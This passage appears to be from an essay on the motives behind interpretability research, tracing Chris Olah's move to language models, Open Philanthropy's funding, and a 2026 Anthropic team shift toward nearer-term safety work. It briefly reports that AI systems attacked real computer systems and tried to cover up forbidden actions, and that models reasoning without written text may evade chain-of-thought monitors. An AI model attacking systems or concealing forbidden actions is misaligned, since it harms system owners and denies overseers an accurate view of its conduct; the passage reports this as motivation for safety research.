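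Changes in what a person works on are harder to attribute to the audience. Olah's move from image classifiers to language models, which were by then the most capable systems, is the best candidate. He left work on InceptionV1 unfinished, though someone who wanted above all to complete it would have had good reason to continue. In the request, he estimated that researchers had reverse-engineered about 30% of the network's neurons, the same share as in his 2020 slides, and he thought this was by far the closest anyone had come to a complete account of a modern network.

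Olah's move to language models is some evidence that safety influenced his choices more after 2020 than before. It isn't conclusive, because many researchers who weren't worried about catastrophe made the same move in those years. The models were new and impressive, and Olah was eager to see what was inside them.

When Open Philanthropy first invited proposals for interpretability research on a large scale, Olah, one of the field's founders, wrote the invitation. Open Philanthropy's staff had already decided to fund alignment work, and Olah explained to them and their applicants how interpretability could contribute. The funders then helped spread his argument to many people who had no part in the earlier work. Influence therefore ran at least partly from Olah to his funders, which complicates the simplest version of the later-safety reading, that effective altruists gave the research a safety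 purpose by paying for it.

Olah doesn't seem to have explicitly said in print that safety had come to matter more to him, though such a statement would settle much of this question. On his home page, he says that he works on "reverse engineering artificial neural networks into human understandable algorithms". He mentions safety only in the next sentence, where he describes Anthropic.

### The turn to nearer-term safety work

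In December 2026, Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team had historically focused on fully understanding the mechanisms of neural networks, but over the previous year had moved towards research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

Lindsey attributes the change to developments in AI. Developers had been able to watch for trouble by reading the reasoning that models write before answering, but newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. Monitors may therefore have to inspect a model's internal activity directly. AI systems had also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators wanted to know what the models had been "thinking".

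These are reasons for the team's current work, and none of them existed when Olah was drawing maps of small networks in 2014. People can also pursue complete understanding because they expect it to make AI safe, so these reasons don't show that the team's earlier research had a purpose other than safety.

A year earlier, the interpretability team at Google DeepMind had moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering and towards problems that have to be solved for advanced AI to go well (Nanda, Smith and colleagues, 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*). Nanda had wanted to reduce the risk from AI since before he took up interpretability. He gave up on complete understanding because, he told 80,000 Hours, it "hasn't really panned out", but his reason for doing the research stayed the same.
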